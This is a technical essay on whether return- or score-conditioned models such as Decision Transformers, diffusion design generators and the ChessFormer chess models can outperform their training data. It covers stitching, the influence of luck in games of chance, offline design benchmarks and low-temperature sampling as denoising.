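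Both proofs measure the agent against the best possible return, a stricter standard than the best example. Suppose the agent at the fairs picks each crust half the time and always adds apple. Its pies average 1.5, half a point below the optimum, so it fails the theorem's standard. But half its pies score 2, and no recorded pie scored more than 1.

This is one reason the proofs don't contradict the graph experiment, where the model also recombined only some of the time. Another is that the random walkers chose each step without regard to where they had come from, so any short route could have appeared in the data, even if the 1,000 recorded walks missed it. Hikers from A, by contrast, never turned right at the junction. The graph model also proposed a new return at every node, so it could raise its target partway along a path, which isn't possible when the target is updated only by subtracting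 the rewards already received.

Zhou and colleagues tested the limitation in a simulated maze. Half the recorded episodes reached the goal by a long detour, and the other half followed the start of a shortcut but stopped before the goal. The average recorded return was 40.7 and the best was 71.8. A Decision Transformer scored 57.2 and imitating the top 10% of episodes scored 54.0, both above the average but well below the best.

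They then added a step before the conditioning. One network learned to predict what each action does in the maze, and another learned to imitate the sources. The two networks together generated imaginary episodes, and the software kept only those with a predicted return above the best in the data. A return-conditioned agent trained on these episodes scored 91.5 in the maze, about 27% more than the best recorded episode. The gain came from the imaginary episodes, which joined the shortcut to the rest of the route, so the agent only had to copy the combined route.

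The same method completed 48%, 51% and 68% of attempts at three simulated robot tasks that required joining two separately recorded phases, while the Decision Transformer completed none. The method depends on accurate predictions, since an error in the learned model could make a bad plan appear to score above the data's maximum. Zhou and colleagues leave environments with randomness as an open problem.

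### Targets beyond the data

Users of Decision Transformers still routinely ask for higher returns than the data contain. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says that people generally set the first target above the theoretical maximum return to push the agent towards better behaviour, but that targets that are much too high or too low make the agent perform worse.

The architecture helps explain why the outcome is hard to predict. In the standard design that Wang and colleagues describe, the target enters the network through a linear layer, so doubling the target roughly doubles the resulting signal. A very high target therefore produces a larger signal than any in training, and no training example has corrected how the later layers respond to it. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, similarly describes a target far above the data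 as a request to extrapolate that training does not constrain. A target slightly above the data can still be useful if the network responds to it as it does to the highest returns in training, but this would still be filtering.

Several recent methods replace extreme targets with more carefully chosen ones. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) questions the assumption in Lee and colleagues' weighting that a higher return always means more expert play, and instead derives the targets from the recorded data. Other researchers, whose work Wang and colleagues review, replace the recorded returns with higher estimates from Q-learning or vary how much history the agent sees. Both changes address the hikers' problem. The Q-learning estimates would value the junction at 1 point even for someone who came from A, and a shorter history would leave out where the agent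 started.

Neither change supplies an action that the sources never took. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) separates this problem from stitching and tests it with a task in which each action is a single number. The training data included only actions greater than 0.5 or less than −0.5, and the best actions lay between those ranges. The test illustrates how hard it is for a Decision Transformer to find an action outside its data. The paper proposes adding a critic, a second network that estimates how good each action is, and using it to shift the agent's choice slightly in the direction the critic rates more highly.

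## Games of chance, where a high score may be luck

The coverage theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues applies only to environments with almost no randomness. In a game of cards or dice, a bad choice sometimes earns a high score. A model that conditions on the score learns the bad choice along with the good ones, and more data doesn't fix this. The best example may have been lucky, so conditioning on its score can lead to worse play than conditioning on a lower one.

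### A gamble that wins half the time

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem with a game in which the agent chooses once among three actions. One always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. The recorded player picked each action a third of the time.

| Action | Share of the data | Chance of earning exactly 1 | Average reward |
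|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | 1/3 | 100% | 1 |
| Small gamble | 1/3 | 50% | −2.5 |
| Large gamble | 1/3 | 0% | −5 |

The small gamble pays 1 when it wins and loses 6 on average when it doesn't. Across all three actions, half of the episodes earn exactly 1. If a user asks for a reward of 1, the reweighting identity gives

P(sure thing | reward of 1) = 1/3 × 1 / 0.5 = 2/3

P(small gamble | reward of 1) = 1/3 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 1/3

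The agent therefore gambles a third of the time and averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17. These probabilities are exact, so a larger dataset only brings the agent closer to them.

The size of the loss doesn't affect the agent's choices, because the same episodes would earn 1 if the gamble lost 6 million instead of 6.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) defines luck as the value of the state that came up minus the average value of the states that could have come up after the same action. By this measure, a win on the small gamble is −2.5 from the choice plus 3.5 from luck. The sure thing's reward of 1 comes entirely from the choice. The return label includes only the total, which is 1 in both cases.

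Conditioning improves on the data's average of −2.17. It also raises the chance of earning exactly 1 from 50% to 83%, consistent with Russo's proof that conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. But earning exactly 1 more often does not necessarily mean earning more on average.

Always taking the most probable action would solve this game, because the sure action is twice as probable as the other. It wouldn't help in an example from *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022), where one action always gives a reward of 10 and the other has a 1% chance of giving 100. Every episode that scored 100 began with the gamble, so an agent asked for 100 gambles every time and averages 1 instead of 10.

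### Which scores an agent can count on

Paster and colleagues generalised the gambling example into a theorem. It concerns a target z that sometimes occurs in the data, and an agent that has learned exactly how the sources acted in the episodes that reached z. According to the theorem, the agent reaches z every time if and only if, at every step,

P(next state | history, action) = P(next state | history, action, episode reaches z)

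The left side describes how the environment behaves in general, and the right side describes how it behaved in the episodes that reached the target. For the small gamble, the probability of a win is 50% on the left and 100% on the right, so the agent can't reliably get a reward of 1. Without chance, both sides give the same certain outcome, and the agent can repeat any score in the data.

The "if" half extends the previous section's result for worlds without chance. If the environment responds as it did in the successful episodes, an agent that copies its choices from those episodes reproduces them in their original proportions. All of those episodes reached z, so the agent does too.

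The "only if" half is too strong. Suppose a mill sends bakers fine or coarse flour with equal probability, and each flour has a recipe that always earns a point. The bakers use the right recipe 90% of the time with fine flour but only 10% of the time with coarse. A model that conditions on earning a point uses the right recipe for whichever flour arrives, so it always succeeds. Yet 90% of the successful pies contain fine flour, compared with half of all pies, so the two sides of the equation differ. The model can still succeed with coarse flour because the bakers sometimes did. A target becomes unreliable only when chance can produce a situation, such as a lost gamble, from which no one in the data ever reached it.

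The theorem also requires an agent that remembers the whole episode. Yang and colleagues refuted an earlier version, which lacked this requirement, with a task where the agent makes two choices and the target is for the second to match the first. An agent that forgets its first choice will succeed only half the time. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem, though they report that agents without memory work well in practice.

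### Labels that leave luck out

The remedy that Paster and colleagues propose, called ESPER, gives each episode the average return of all episodes in which the agent behaved in a similar way. It has three phases:

1. A network sorts the episodes into groups. Its training favours groups that help a second network predict the agent's actions, and penalises groups that help a third network predict what the environment will do next.
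2. Another network learns the average return of each group.
3. A Decision Transformer trains on the recorded actions, with these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the gambling game, a group containing only winning gambles would reveal the result, so the penalty pushes winning and losing gambles into the same group. Ideally, each action has one group, and every small gamble gets the label −2.5, whether it won or lost. No gamble then has the label 1, so a request for 1 always produces the sure thing.

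Paster and colleagues also tested ESPER on two larger games. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column when it should. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Half the recorded games come from a nearly perfect player that makes some random moves, and half from a gambler that drops every piece into the rightmost column and wins only if the opponent fails to block it.

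The third game is a shortened version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles together to make larger ones while new tiles appear at random. The agent scores 1 if it makes a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. The recordings mix random play with play by a trained agent.

| Task | Steps of recorded play | Return conditioning | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 100,000 | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
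| Connect Four | 1 million | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 5 million | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The best possible average is 1.0 in all three games. On 2048, return conditioning did no better with all 5 million steps than with 5% of them.

The size of ESPER's advantage in Connect Four is uncertain because the reported scores for the agent that imitates wins conflict. The table gives its average as 0.80, but the paper's text gives it as no more than 0.2, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. A rough calculation comes closer to the table. If the gambler wins 20% of its games and the careful player wins all of them, one win in six belongs to the gambler, so an agent that imitates the wins gambles in a sixth of its games and averages about 0.73.

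A newer result also weakens the case against return conditioning on 2048. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.93 for an ordinary Decision Transformer using the same kind of data, well above ESPER's 0.81. The agent always takes its most probable action, which may explain the difference, since doing so would also solve the gambling game.

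None of these agents could have beaten the best example in Connect Four or 2048, because a win scores 1, the maximum, and the recordings already contain wins. The tests measure how reliably an agent wins. ESPER's labels are group averages, so its highest sensible target is the best group's average. That target is closer to the best source's average than to the best example's score. In 2048, the averages ESPER learned matched the performance of the players who produced the data.

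### Conditioning on what the agent controls

Dichotomy of Control, the method of Yang and colleagues, replaces the return with a learned code z that summarises how an episode continues. The code may carry information about the agent's later actions, but none about chance. The method expresses this restriction through mutual information (MI), which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

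MI(reward; z | history, action) = 0

MI(next state; z | history, action) = 0

A separate network estimates the average return for each code. Before the agent acts, the software samples many codes and uses the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that, with perfect training, the agent's average return equals this estimate. This holds because the agent reproduces all the episodes that share a code, with losses as frequent as in the data.

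Dichotomy of Control tested its method on a choice between two options. One wins 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the choices in the training data. The other wins 10% of the time and makes up the remaining 90%. Each option therefore produces the same number of wins (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1), so a model conditioned on winning chooses each half the time and wins 50% of the time. Taking the most probable action doesn't help, since the two are tied. With 1,000 recorded choices, the paper's method came close to the best possible success rate of 90%.

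The method also did better on FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a slippery grid and sometimes slides sideways. The Decision Transformer did about as well when the recorded play was good. When 70% of the recorded moves were random, it did little better than plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stitch, or join good parts of different episodes. It does remove the influence of lucky episodes.

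A high score may also be luck if the opponent was weak. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) conditions on the average return an action would earn against the strongest opponent. In one of the paper's games, a safe action always earns 8. Against the best opponent, a risky action earns 5 with probability 90% and 15 with probability 10%, for an average of 6. An earlier method that ignored these probabilities would have valued the risky action at 15. The new method had the best worst-case results across five small games.

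*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) keeps the requested return but adds a penalty during training whenever a higher request produces an action with a lower estimated value. These estimates average over chance outcomes, so one lucky episode has less influence on them.

### Why extreme requests favour luck

Rawat observes that conditioning on a high return favours actions that sometimes return a lot over actions with a high average return. Russo demonstrates the effect with 100 options whose rewards range from 0 to 1. One reliably gives about 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but usually give close to either 0 or 1. The sources pick all 100 equally often, and a reward counts as a success if it exceeds some threshold.

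If the 99 volatile options are identical, with both parameters of their beta distribution set to 0.5, the middle of Russo's range, each exceeds a threshold of 0.8 about 30% of the time, compared with about 92% for the reliable option. But each exceeds a threshold of 0.99 in 6.4% of cases, compared with only 1.5% for the reliable option.

| What counts as a success | Share of choices that go to the reliable option | Average payment |
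|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| A payment above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| A payment above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A moderately high threshold helps, while an extreme one makes the agent worse than the sources it learned from. Russo describes a safer rule that marks each episode as a success with a probability equal to its return. A return of 0.7, for example, counts as a success 70% of the time. The success rate then equals the average return, and conditioning on success can't lower that average. But the improvement is smaller, and the reliable option's share rises to only 1.8%.

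Luck matters more among the highest scores. Suppose Ben and Cleo each enter the same pie at the village fair every time, and their marks vary only with the judges' moods. Cleo's marks were 2, 4 and 9, and Ben's were 6, 6 and 6. A model asked for a 9 writes Cleo's recipe, which averages 5, while a model asked for a 6 writes Ben's, which averages 6.

If these averages reflect the true quality of the pies, no recipe is worth more than 6, one point above the fair's average of 5. A mark of 7 is two points above average, so luck accounts for at least half of those points. For a 9, luck accounts for at least three of the four extra points. Luck's share grows with the mark because quality can't exceed 6. If quality and luck both followed bell curves, luck's share would stay the same as marks rose, though the number of points due to luck would still grow.

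Averaging scores over repeated attempts reduces the effect of luck. If quality and luck each account for half the variance of a single score, luck accounts for only a fifth of the variance when four scores are averaged, and about 6% when 16 are. The scores have to be for the same behaviour, which is why ESPER groups similar behaviour before averaging.

Luck can be a large part of the score even for a capable agent. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, trained a small language model to handle customer requests with software tools that failed at random. To measure luck, Sakib ran the model on the same tasks under eight patterns of tool failure, with eight attempts for each. The pattern of failures explained 33% to 38% of the variance in reward before training and 44% to 53% afterwards. Sakib chose the mix of failures to make luck matter, so these figures don't show how large its share would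 be in ordinary use.

This kind of luck matters less in writing text because, as Russo notes, the environment is deterministic. Chance can still affect the score, for example when a generous reader rates a text or an author becomes famous partly by luck.

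## Design problems with the best designs withheld

Luck matters less when the output is a design, such as a DNA sequence or a robot's body, because researchers can measure the same design repeatedly. In offline design, a model learns from a fixed set of scored designs and must propose better ones without new measurements. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review named after another term for the field, treats offline design as a form of conditional generation.

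Researchers usually test these methods by withholding the highest-scoring designs from training. The best of a few hundred proposals then nearly always beats the best design the model saw. Typical proposals beat it less reliably, and on some tasks even random designs would often beat it.

### What the benchmark hides

Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Design-Bench*, assembled eight tasks, seven of which are in regular use:

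- **TF Bind 8 and TF Bind 10:** find a DNA sequence of 8 or 10 letters that binds strongly to a particular protein.
- **Ant and D'Kitty:** choose the size, angle and position of a simulated four-legged robot's limbs so that it moves well.
- **NAS:** choose the layers of a neural network that classifies images.
- **Superconductor:** find a material that superconducts at a high temperature.
- **ChEMBL:** find a molecule with a high value of one chemical property.

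Before training, the benchmark removes the top 50% of designs from TF Bind 8 and ChEMBL, the top 40% from the two robot tasks, about 30% from NAS and 20% from Superconductor. It reports scores on a scale where 0 is the worst design in the full collection, including the removed designs, and 1 is the best.

Trabucco and colleagues explain that a model could beat every design in its training data by recombining their parts, if a design's score is the sum of its parts' scores. The two-part pie was scored this way, but deleting every pie that scored 2 leaves data in which a good crust always comes with a bad filling. A perfect imitator would learn that a good crust and a good filling never go together, so only a model that generalises from the separate parts can propose the missing pie.

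### From a score to a design

One approach is to train a network to predict a design's score, then search for the design with the highest prediction. This often fails because the search finds designs whose scores the network badly overestimates. Score-conditioned generators instead take a score as input and produce a design.

Kumar and Levine (2019), in *Model Inversion Networks for Model-Based Optimization*, trained a generator that produces a design from a score and some random numbers, which are needed because many designs can share a score. Training gives more weight to high-scoring designs. To choose which score to request, the method trains a separate score predictor and searches for the generated design with the highest predicted score, as long as that prediction is close to the requested score. For example, a requested score of 12 is too high if it produces a design with a predicted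 score of 7.

One test of the method used photographs of faces, with younger faces scoring higher. A model trained on people over 15 produced faces that looked 13.6 years old on average and 12.2 at the youngest. For a model trained on people over 25, the average was 26.2 and the minimum was 23.9. These ages came from 13 people who judged which of two faces was older. Some people over 25 look younger than they are, so a generated face that looks 23.9 may not look younger than every face in the training data.

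*Generative Pretraining for Black-box Optimization* (Mashkaria, Krishnamoorthy and Grover, 2022) introduced BONET, which learns from sequences of designs. To build each sequence, BONET draws designs from the data, favouring those with high scores, and sorts them from worst to best. It labels each design with a regret budget, the total amount by which that design and all later ones fall short of the best possible score. If the best possible score is 10 and the designs score 4, 6 and 9, the shortfalls are 6, 4 and 1, so the budgets are 11, 5 and 1.

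A transformer then learns to predict each design from the earlier ones and their budgets, much as a Decision Transformer predicts actions from returns-to-go. To get new designs, the user supplies 64 designs from the data in rising order of score and requests 64 more with a budget at or near zero. A budget of zero means that every new design must be perfect, and no training sequence contains a perfect design. Calculating the budgets requires an estimate of the best possible score.

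Mashkaria and colleagues first tested BONET on a function of two variables, using 5,000 random points with the top 10% removed. The best remaining point scored −6.12, and the function's maximum is −0.40. The best of BONET's 128 proposals averaged −1.79. Beating the data was easy here, since about 13 of 128 random points would have scored above −6.12, but BONET closed most of the gap to the maximum.

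*Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization* (Krishnamoorthy, Mashkaria and Grover, 2023) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. During training, the software adds random noise to a design, and the network learns to predict that noise given the design's score. To generate a design, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps. The method, DDOM, sets the requested score to the best score in the training data and no higher. On the same two-variable function, again without the top 10%, its proposals beat the best remaining point. They were best when the requested score equalled that point's score and got worse when it was higher.

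### Classifier-free guidance

DDOM gets past its request with a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed for images. During training, the software sometimes leaves out the label, so the same network learns to predict noise both with and without it. During generation, the software combines the two predictions:

guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with label − w × prediction without label

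The setting w controls the strength of the guidance. At w = 0 the model only conditions on the label. Higher values exaggerate whatever distinguishes designs with that label from designs in general. In terms of probabilities, the result is roughly

P(x | g) × [P(x | g) / P(x)]^w

Conditioning on score g multiplies the probability of design x by the ratio in brackets. Guidance multiplies it by that ratio another w times.

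When every pie that scored 2 is deleted from the dataset, a model can be asked for a 1, the best remaining score. One in 11 of the remaining crusts is good, but among pies that scored 1, half are, and the same is true of fillings. A model that chooses the two parts separately therefore makes each one good half the time, so a quarter of its pies score 2, half score 1 and a quarter score 0. Its typical pie only equals the best example in the data, but almost any batch will contain a pie that scores 2.

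With w = 2, the value DDOM uses, guidance multiplies the weight of a good crust by (0.5 ÷ 1/11)² = 30.25 and that of a bad one by (0.5 ÷ 10/11)² ≈ 0.30, so good crusts become 100 times as likely as bad ones. Each part is then good 99% of the time, and 98% of the pies score 2, even though the requested score was only 1.

This works only because the model treats the parts separately. If good fillings ruin good crusts, the guided model will still pair them 98% of the time.

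Guidance can also push an amount past its usual range. Suppose recipes average 150 grams of butter, with a standard deviation of 20, while top-rated recipes average 170, with a standard deviation of 14. If both follow bell curves, guidance with w = 2 raises the average to 180 grams and narrows the standard deviation to 10. The model has extrapolated, but the extra butter may or may not improve the recipe.

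Guidance typically narrows the range of samples a model generates. In an illustration with three classes, Ho and Salimans show that guidance moves each class away from the others and shrinks it into a smaller region, so samples vary less and match their label more closely. But on the Superconductor task, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues found that DDOM performed very poorly without guidance.

### The best proposal and the typical one

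Trabucco and colleagues report the best of 128 proposals from each method. The results below use 256 proposals, except for NAS, which uses 128. Each pair gives the best proposal's score, then the median score. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues compare only the best proposals and leave out NAS.

| Task | How proposals are scored | Best training design | Model inversion networks | BONET | DDOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
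| TF Bind 8 | Laboratory measurements | 0.439 | 0.938 / 0.425 | 0.975 / 0.505 | 0.971 |
| TF Bind 10 | Laboratory measurements | 0.467 | 0.659 / 0.471 | 0.681 / 0.496 | 0.688 |
| Ant | Simulator | 0.565 | 0.942 / 0.651 | 0.976 / 0.819 | 0.957 |
| D'Kitty | Simulator | 0.884 | 0.944 / 0.890 | 0.954 / 0.907 | 0.926 |
| NAS | Training the network | 0.436 | 0.717 / 0.433 | 0.724 / 0.571 | – |
| Superconductor | Learned predictor | 0.399 | 0.484 / 0.330 | 0.437 / 0.369 | 0.560 |
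| ChEMBL | Learned predictor | 0.605 | 0.653 / 0.633 | 0.654 / 0.630 | 0.633 |

Every method's best proposal beats the best training design on all seven tasks, but BONET's median beats it on only six. The median for model inversion networks beats it on four, though by less than 0.01 on two of those.

Someone has to measure all 256 proposals to find the best one, so the first number in each pair depends on an external scorer as well as the model. The median is a better guide to what a user gets from a single proposal.

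The best-of-batch results also depend on how much of the data the benchmark withheld. The training set for TF Bind 8 is the lower-scoring half of all possible sequences, so a random sequence beats the best training design about half the time. The NAS benchmark sampled networks at random and then removed about the top 30%, so a random network beats the best training network more than a quarter of the time. A batch of 128 random designs is practically certain to beat the best training example on either task.

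The medians are more informative here. On TF Bind 8, a typical random sequence scores about 0.44, slightly above the median of 0.425 for model inversion networks. BONET's median was higher, at 0.505, though its standard deviation between runs was 0.055. On NAS, a typical random network would score below the best training design, while BONET's median proposal scored well above it.

The Ant task gives the best evidence that a score-conditioned generator can beat its training data, because the simulator scores each new body directly. BONET's median score converts to about 413 in the simulator's own units, compared with 165 for the best robot in the training data. On D'Kitty, the median gain is small.

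The Superconductor and ChEMBL results are weaker evidence because nobody made the proposed materials or molecules. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, estimated their scores after training on the full collection, including the hidden designs. On designs kept out of its training, its ranking correlated with the measured ranking at about 0.92 for superconductors and 0.71 for molecules. It may be less accurate on proposals unlike anything in the collection.

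DDOM's best superconductor has a predicted critical temperature of 103.6 kelvin, compared with 74 for the best training example. But when Krishnamoorthy and colleagues added noise as large as the best training score to the training labels, the best of 256 proposals still reached 79.4. A model can learn little about quality from such noisy labels, so some of DDOM's margin probably comes from choosing the best of many proposals.

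ChEMBL is even less useful. Seven other methods in BONET's comparison, including model inversion networks, all had a median of 0.633, which is also the score of DDOM's best proposal. The forest may be giving most molecules the same prediction. In Trabucco and colleagues' test, the best proposal from model inversion networks scored 0.000 on this task, compared with the 0.653 in the table.

None of the three generators reached 1 on any task, so none beat the best hidden design. They did produce designs in the range the benchmark had removed, but the process behind the data had already reached that range. Methods that don't condition on a score can also reach it. Searching for the highest predicted score, which can be misled by errors in the predictor, reached 0.981 on TF Bind 8, and a form of Bayesian optimization that accounts for the predictor's uncertainty averaged slightly above 1 on NAS.

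### How far the target can rise

Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, calculated how far the average score of a diffusion model's designs can fall below a target *a*. They assume that describing a design takes more than *d* numbers, but that valid designs vary in only *d* independent directions. The score is a weighted sum of a design's positions along those directions, minus a penalty for straying outside them.

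Their bound on the shortfall adds up three errors. One comes from estimating the score from labelled examples, another from imperfectly learning which valid designs go with the target, and the last from generating invalid designs. In a simplified case, the second error grows in proportion to

a · max(a, d) · n^(−1/6)

where n is the number of unlabelled training designs. Doubling a target below d doubles this error, while doubling one above d quadruples it. Halving the error by adding data takes 64 times as many designs.

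True scores in this setup average 0 and have a standard deviation of at most 1, so with d = 16 the change at d comes at least 16 standard deviations above the average, far beyond any example in a realistic dataset. The guarantee extends that far because the score is a weighted sum, and a model can learn the weights from ordinary designs. Real scores may not be weighted sums. The formula also gives only an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't show where quality starts to fall.

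In a simulation in which 16 of 64 directions were meaningful, the average score at first rose almost in proportion to the target. As the target rose further, the generated designs moved further from valid ones and the score fell. Yuan and colleagues also steered Stable Diffusion, an image generator, towards higher values of an artificial score that favoured colourful scenes. Higher targets raised the predicted score but widened the gap between it and the true score. The images became more vivid, but their quality eventually declined.

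A later analysis, *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024), obtains a guarantee without a separate estimate of the score function. The guarantee still depends on how much the requested designs differ from the training data.

### Results since 2025

Researchers have continued to improve on these scores. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) compares 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks. The paper's own method, UGTL, generates whole paths of improving designs and had the best average rank. On all five tasks, the best proposal in UGTL's batch beat both the best training design and BONET's best proposal.

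However, in *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report state-of-the-art results with a diffusion model that predicts scores from designs, the reverse of score-conditioned generation. They argue that going from scores to designs is an ill-posed problem. Their method also discourages proposals far from the training data.

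*Property-Isometric Variational Autoencoders for Sequence Modeling and Design* (2025) reports laboratory tests of a related method. Its model arranges DNA sequences by their properties and generates new ones from chosen regions of that arrangement. The researchers synthesised 90 of the most promising candidates for emitting near-infrared light or light of two colours. In the best group, two-colour emission was 7.7 times as common as in the training data. This shows that the model can make a rare property more common, which is filtering. The experiment did not measure whether any new sequence had more of the property than the best one in the data.

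## A chess model that outplays the players it learned from

Zhang and colleagues used chess to test low-temperature sampling, which favours a model's most probable outputs and needs no scores. They trained three models on the games of weak players, and two of them played better than the highest-rated players in their data.

The gain comes from denoising, so it depends on what kind of mistakes the players make. The third model did no better than its best players, and it is still unclear why.

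### Training and rating ChessFormer

The games came from Lichess, a chess website where the average player is rated around 1500. Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion games from January to October 2023 and made three datasets, one with only players rated up to 1000, one up to 1300 and one up to 1500. They trained a transformer with 50 million parameters on each dataset and called the models ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500.

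A ChessFormer reads a game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", and learns to predict the next character. It never receives the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The text includes the game's result, but only after the last move, so the model can't use it to predict moves. A ChessFormer therefore isn't quality-conditioned, and users have no way to request stronger play.

Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish, a chess engine with adjustable strength, to rate the models. To place the engine on the Lichess scale, they first had it play several hundred games against three Maia bots, which imitate human players of different ratings. This gave ratings of 1552 ± 45 for level 1, 1842 ± 45 for level 3 and 2142 ± 59 for level 5. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

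| Model | Highest rating in its data | Rating at a temperature of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| ChessFormer 1000 | 1000 | about 1450 to 1500 |
| ChessFormer 1300 | 1300 | about 1500 |
| ChessFormer 1500 | 1500 | no clear gain over its data |

The first row gives a range because the paper reports a rating of around 1500 for ChessFormer 1000 in one place and about 1450 in another. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent is expected to score about 93%, and a player rated 200 points above is expected to score about 76%. The advantage over the players disappeared at higher temperatures.

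These ratings are indirect because the models played only against an engine, not people rated 1000 or 1300, and the engine's own rating came from games against bots. A 100-point error in the engine's rating would hardly matter for ChessFormer 1000, but it would halve ChessFormer 1300's lead.

The weakest Maia bot, which inspired Zhang and colleagues, had already shown signs of the same effect. It learned only from players rated 1100 to 1200 but plays at about 1500 on Lichess.

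### Averages and votes

To transcend its sources in Zhang and colleagues' sense, a model has to beat the best source's average. If R is the average reward over some set of test positions, this means

R(model) > max over i of R(source i)

Their first result is that plain imitation can't achieve this under three assumptions. The data are unlimited, the model can learn any pattern in them, and every position is equally likely to have come from any of the k sources. A perfect imitator then gives each move the average of the probabilities that the sources give it:

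P(move | position) = [P₁(move | position) + … + Pₖ(move | position)] / k

A perfect imitator's average reward is therefore the average of its sources' rewards, which can't exceed the highest of them. This is why a perfect imitator of the three bakers couldn't match Ben's average.

Sampling at low temperature turns the average of the players into a vote. Zhang and colleagues describe a beginner playing in an auditorium full of 1000-rated players, who all shout a move each turn. If the beginner always plays the loudest suggestion, they avoid most of the blunders, because those are scattered across different moves.

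Suppose two players vote on a move in a position with only one good move. Each chooses the good move only 40% of the time and a particular blunder the other 60%, but the two players make different blunders.

| Move | Player A | Player B | Model, T = 1 | Model, T = 0.5 | Model, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good move | 40% | 40% | 40% | 47% | 90% |
| A's blunder | 60% | 0% | 30% | 26.5% | 5% |
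| B's blunder | 0% | 60% | 30% | 26.5% | 5% |

Both players blunder more often than they play the good move. The good move is still the most common choice overall, at 40%, because the other 60% is split among different blunders. A model that copies the players exactly also plays the good move 40% of the time, but at a temperature near 0 it plays it almost every time. Lowering the temperature works whenever the good move is more common than any single alternative, even if it is chosen less than half the time.

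If both players instead favoured the same blunder, the model would assign it a probability of 60% and the good move 40%. Near temperature 0, the model would always blunder and do worse than either player.

Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that the model beats the best source at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always taking the most probable move does too. This nearly restates the problem, but it is useful because it reduces the question to how good the sources' most popular moves are.

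They then give two cases in which the popular moves are certain to be good. The first case has only one player, who plays the best move except when choosing at random. Suppose there are 30 legal moves and the player chooses at random 90% of the time. The best move then has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/30 = 13%, and each of the others has 3%. A model that learns these probabilities from the player's games and always takes the most probable move will play perfectly.

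This case shows that the vote can be among one person's repeated decisions as well as among different people, since a person's sound decisions can outnumber the lapses. Researchers knew of this effect long before language models. A simple formula fitted to an expert's judgments is often more accurate than the expert, because it applies the expert's rule without the day-to-day inconsistency.

In the second case, suppose five specialists each play one kind of position perfectly and choose at random among ten moves in the other four. Over an even mix of positions, each player is right 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28% of the time. Averaged over the five players, the good move in any one position also has a probability of 28%, while each bad move has 8%. At a temperature of 1, the model is right 28% of the time, and at a temperature near 0, it is always right.

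Real chess differs from these cases because people don't blunder uniformly at random, and a good trap catches many of them in the same way. Most positions also have no actual vote, because after about 15 moves nearly every position in the data is unique and has only one recorded move. For a vote to happen, ChessFormer has to treat similar positions as the same. Zhang and colleagues present a map of the network's internal states, in which games with similar winning chances lie near each other, as a sign that it does this. The map makes this explanation plausible but doesn't test it.

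The votes probably don't count equally either. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained a model with the design that ChessFormer builds on, also without giving it ratings. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. Such a model can estimate how strong the players are from their moves so far, and may give more weight to what similar players would do next.

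The proof about plain imitation also assumes that the model can copy everything its sources do. Theory on weak-to-strong training, in which a capable model (the student) learns from the labels of a weaker one (the supervisor), drops this assumption. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) reviews several results that tie the student's gain to its misfit, meaning how far it fails to reproduce the supervisor's labels. It also reviews results showing that the student can outperform its supervisor because regularisation or early stopping keeps it from fitting the labels too closely. A student may therefore become more accurate than its supervisor, without any change in temperature, because it can't reproduce the supervisor's mistakes.

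### A few positions matter most

To find where the improvement comes from, Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played against Stockfish level 1 at a temperature of 0.001. The model made about 38 moves per game. For each one, they sampled 100 moves from the same model at a temperature of 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every move.

| Temperature | Mean chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | One of Stockfish's top five |
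|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the mean chance of winning by 2.15 ± 0.17 percentage points. It made little difference in most positions, but in some it raised the chance by more than 5 points.

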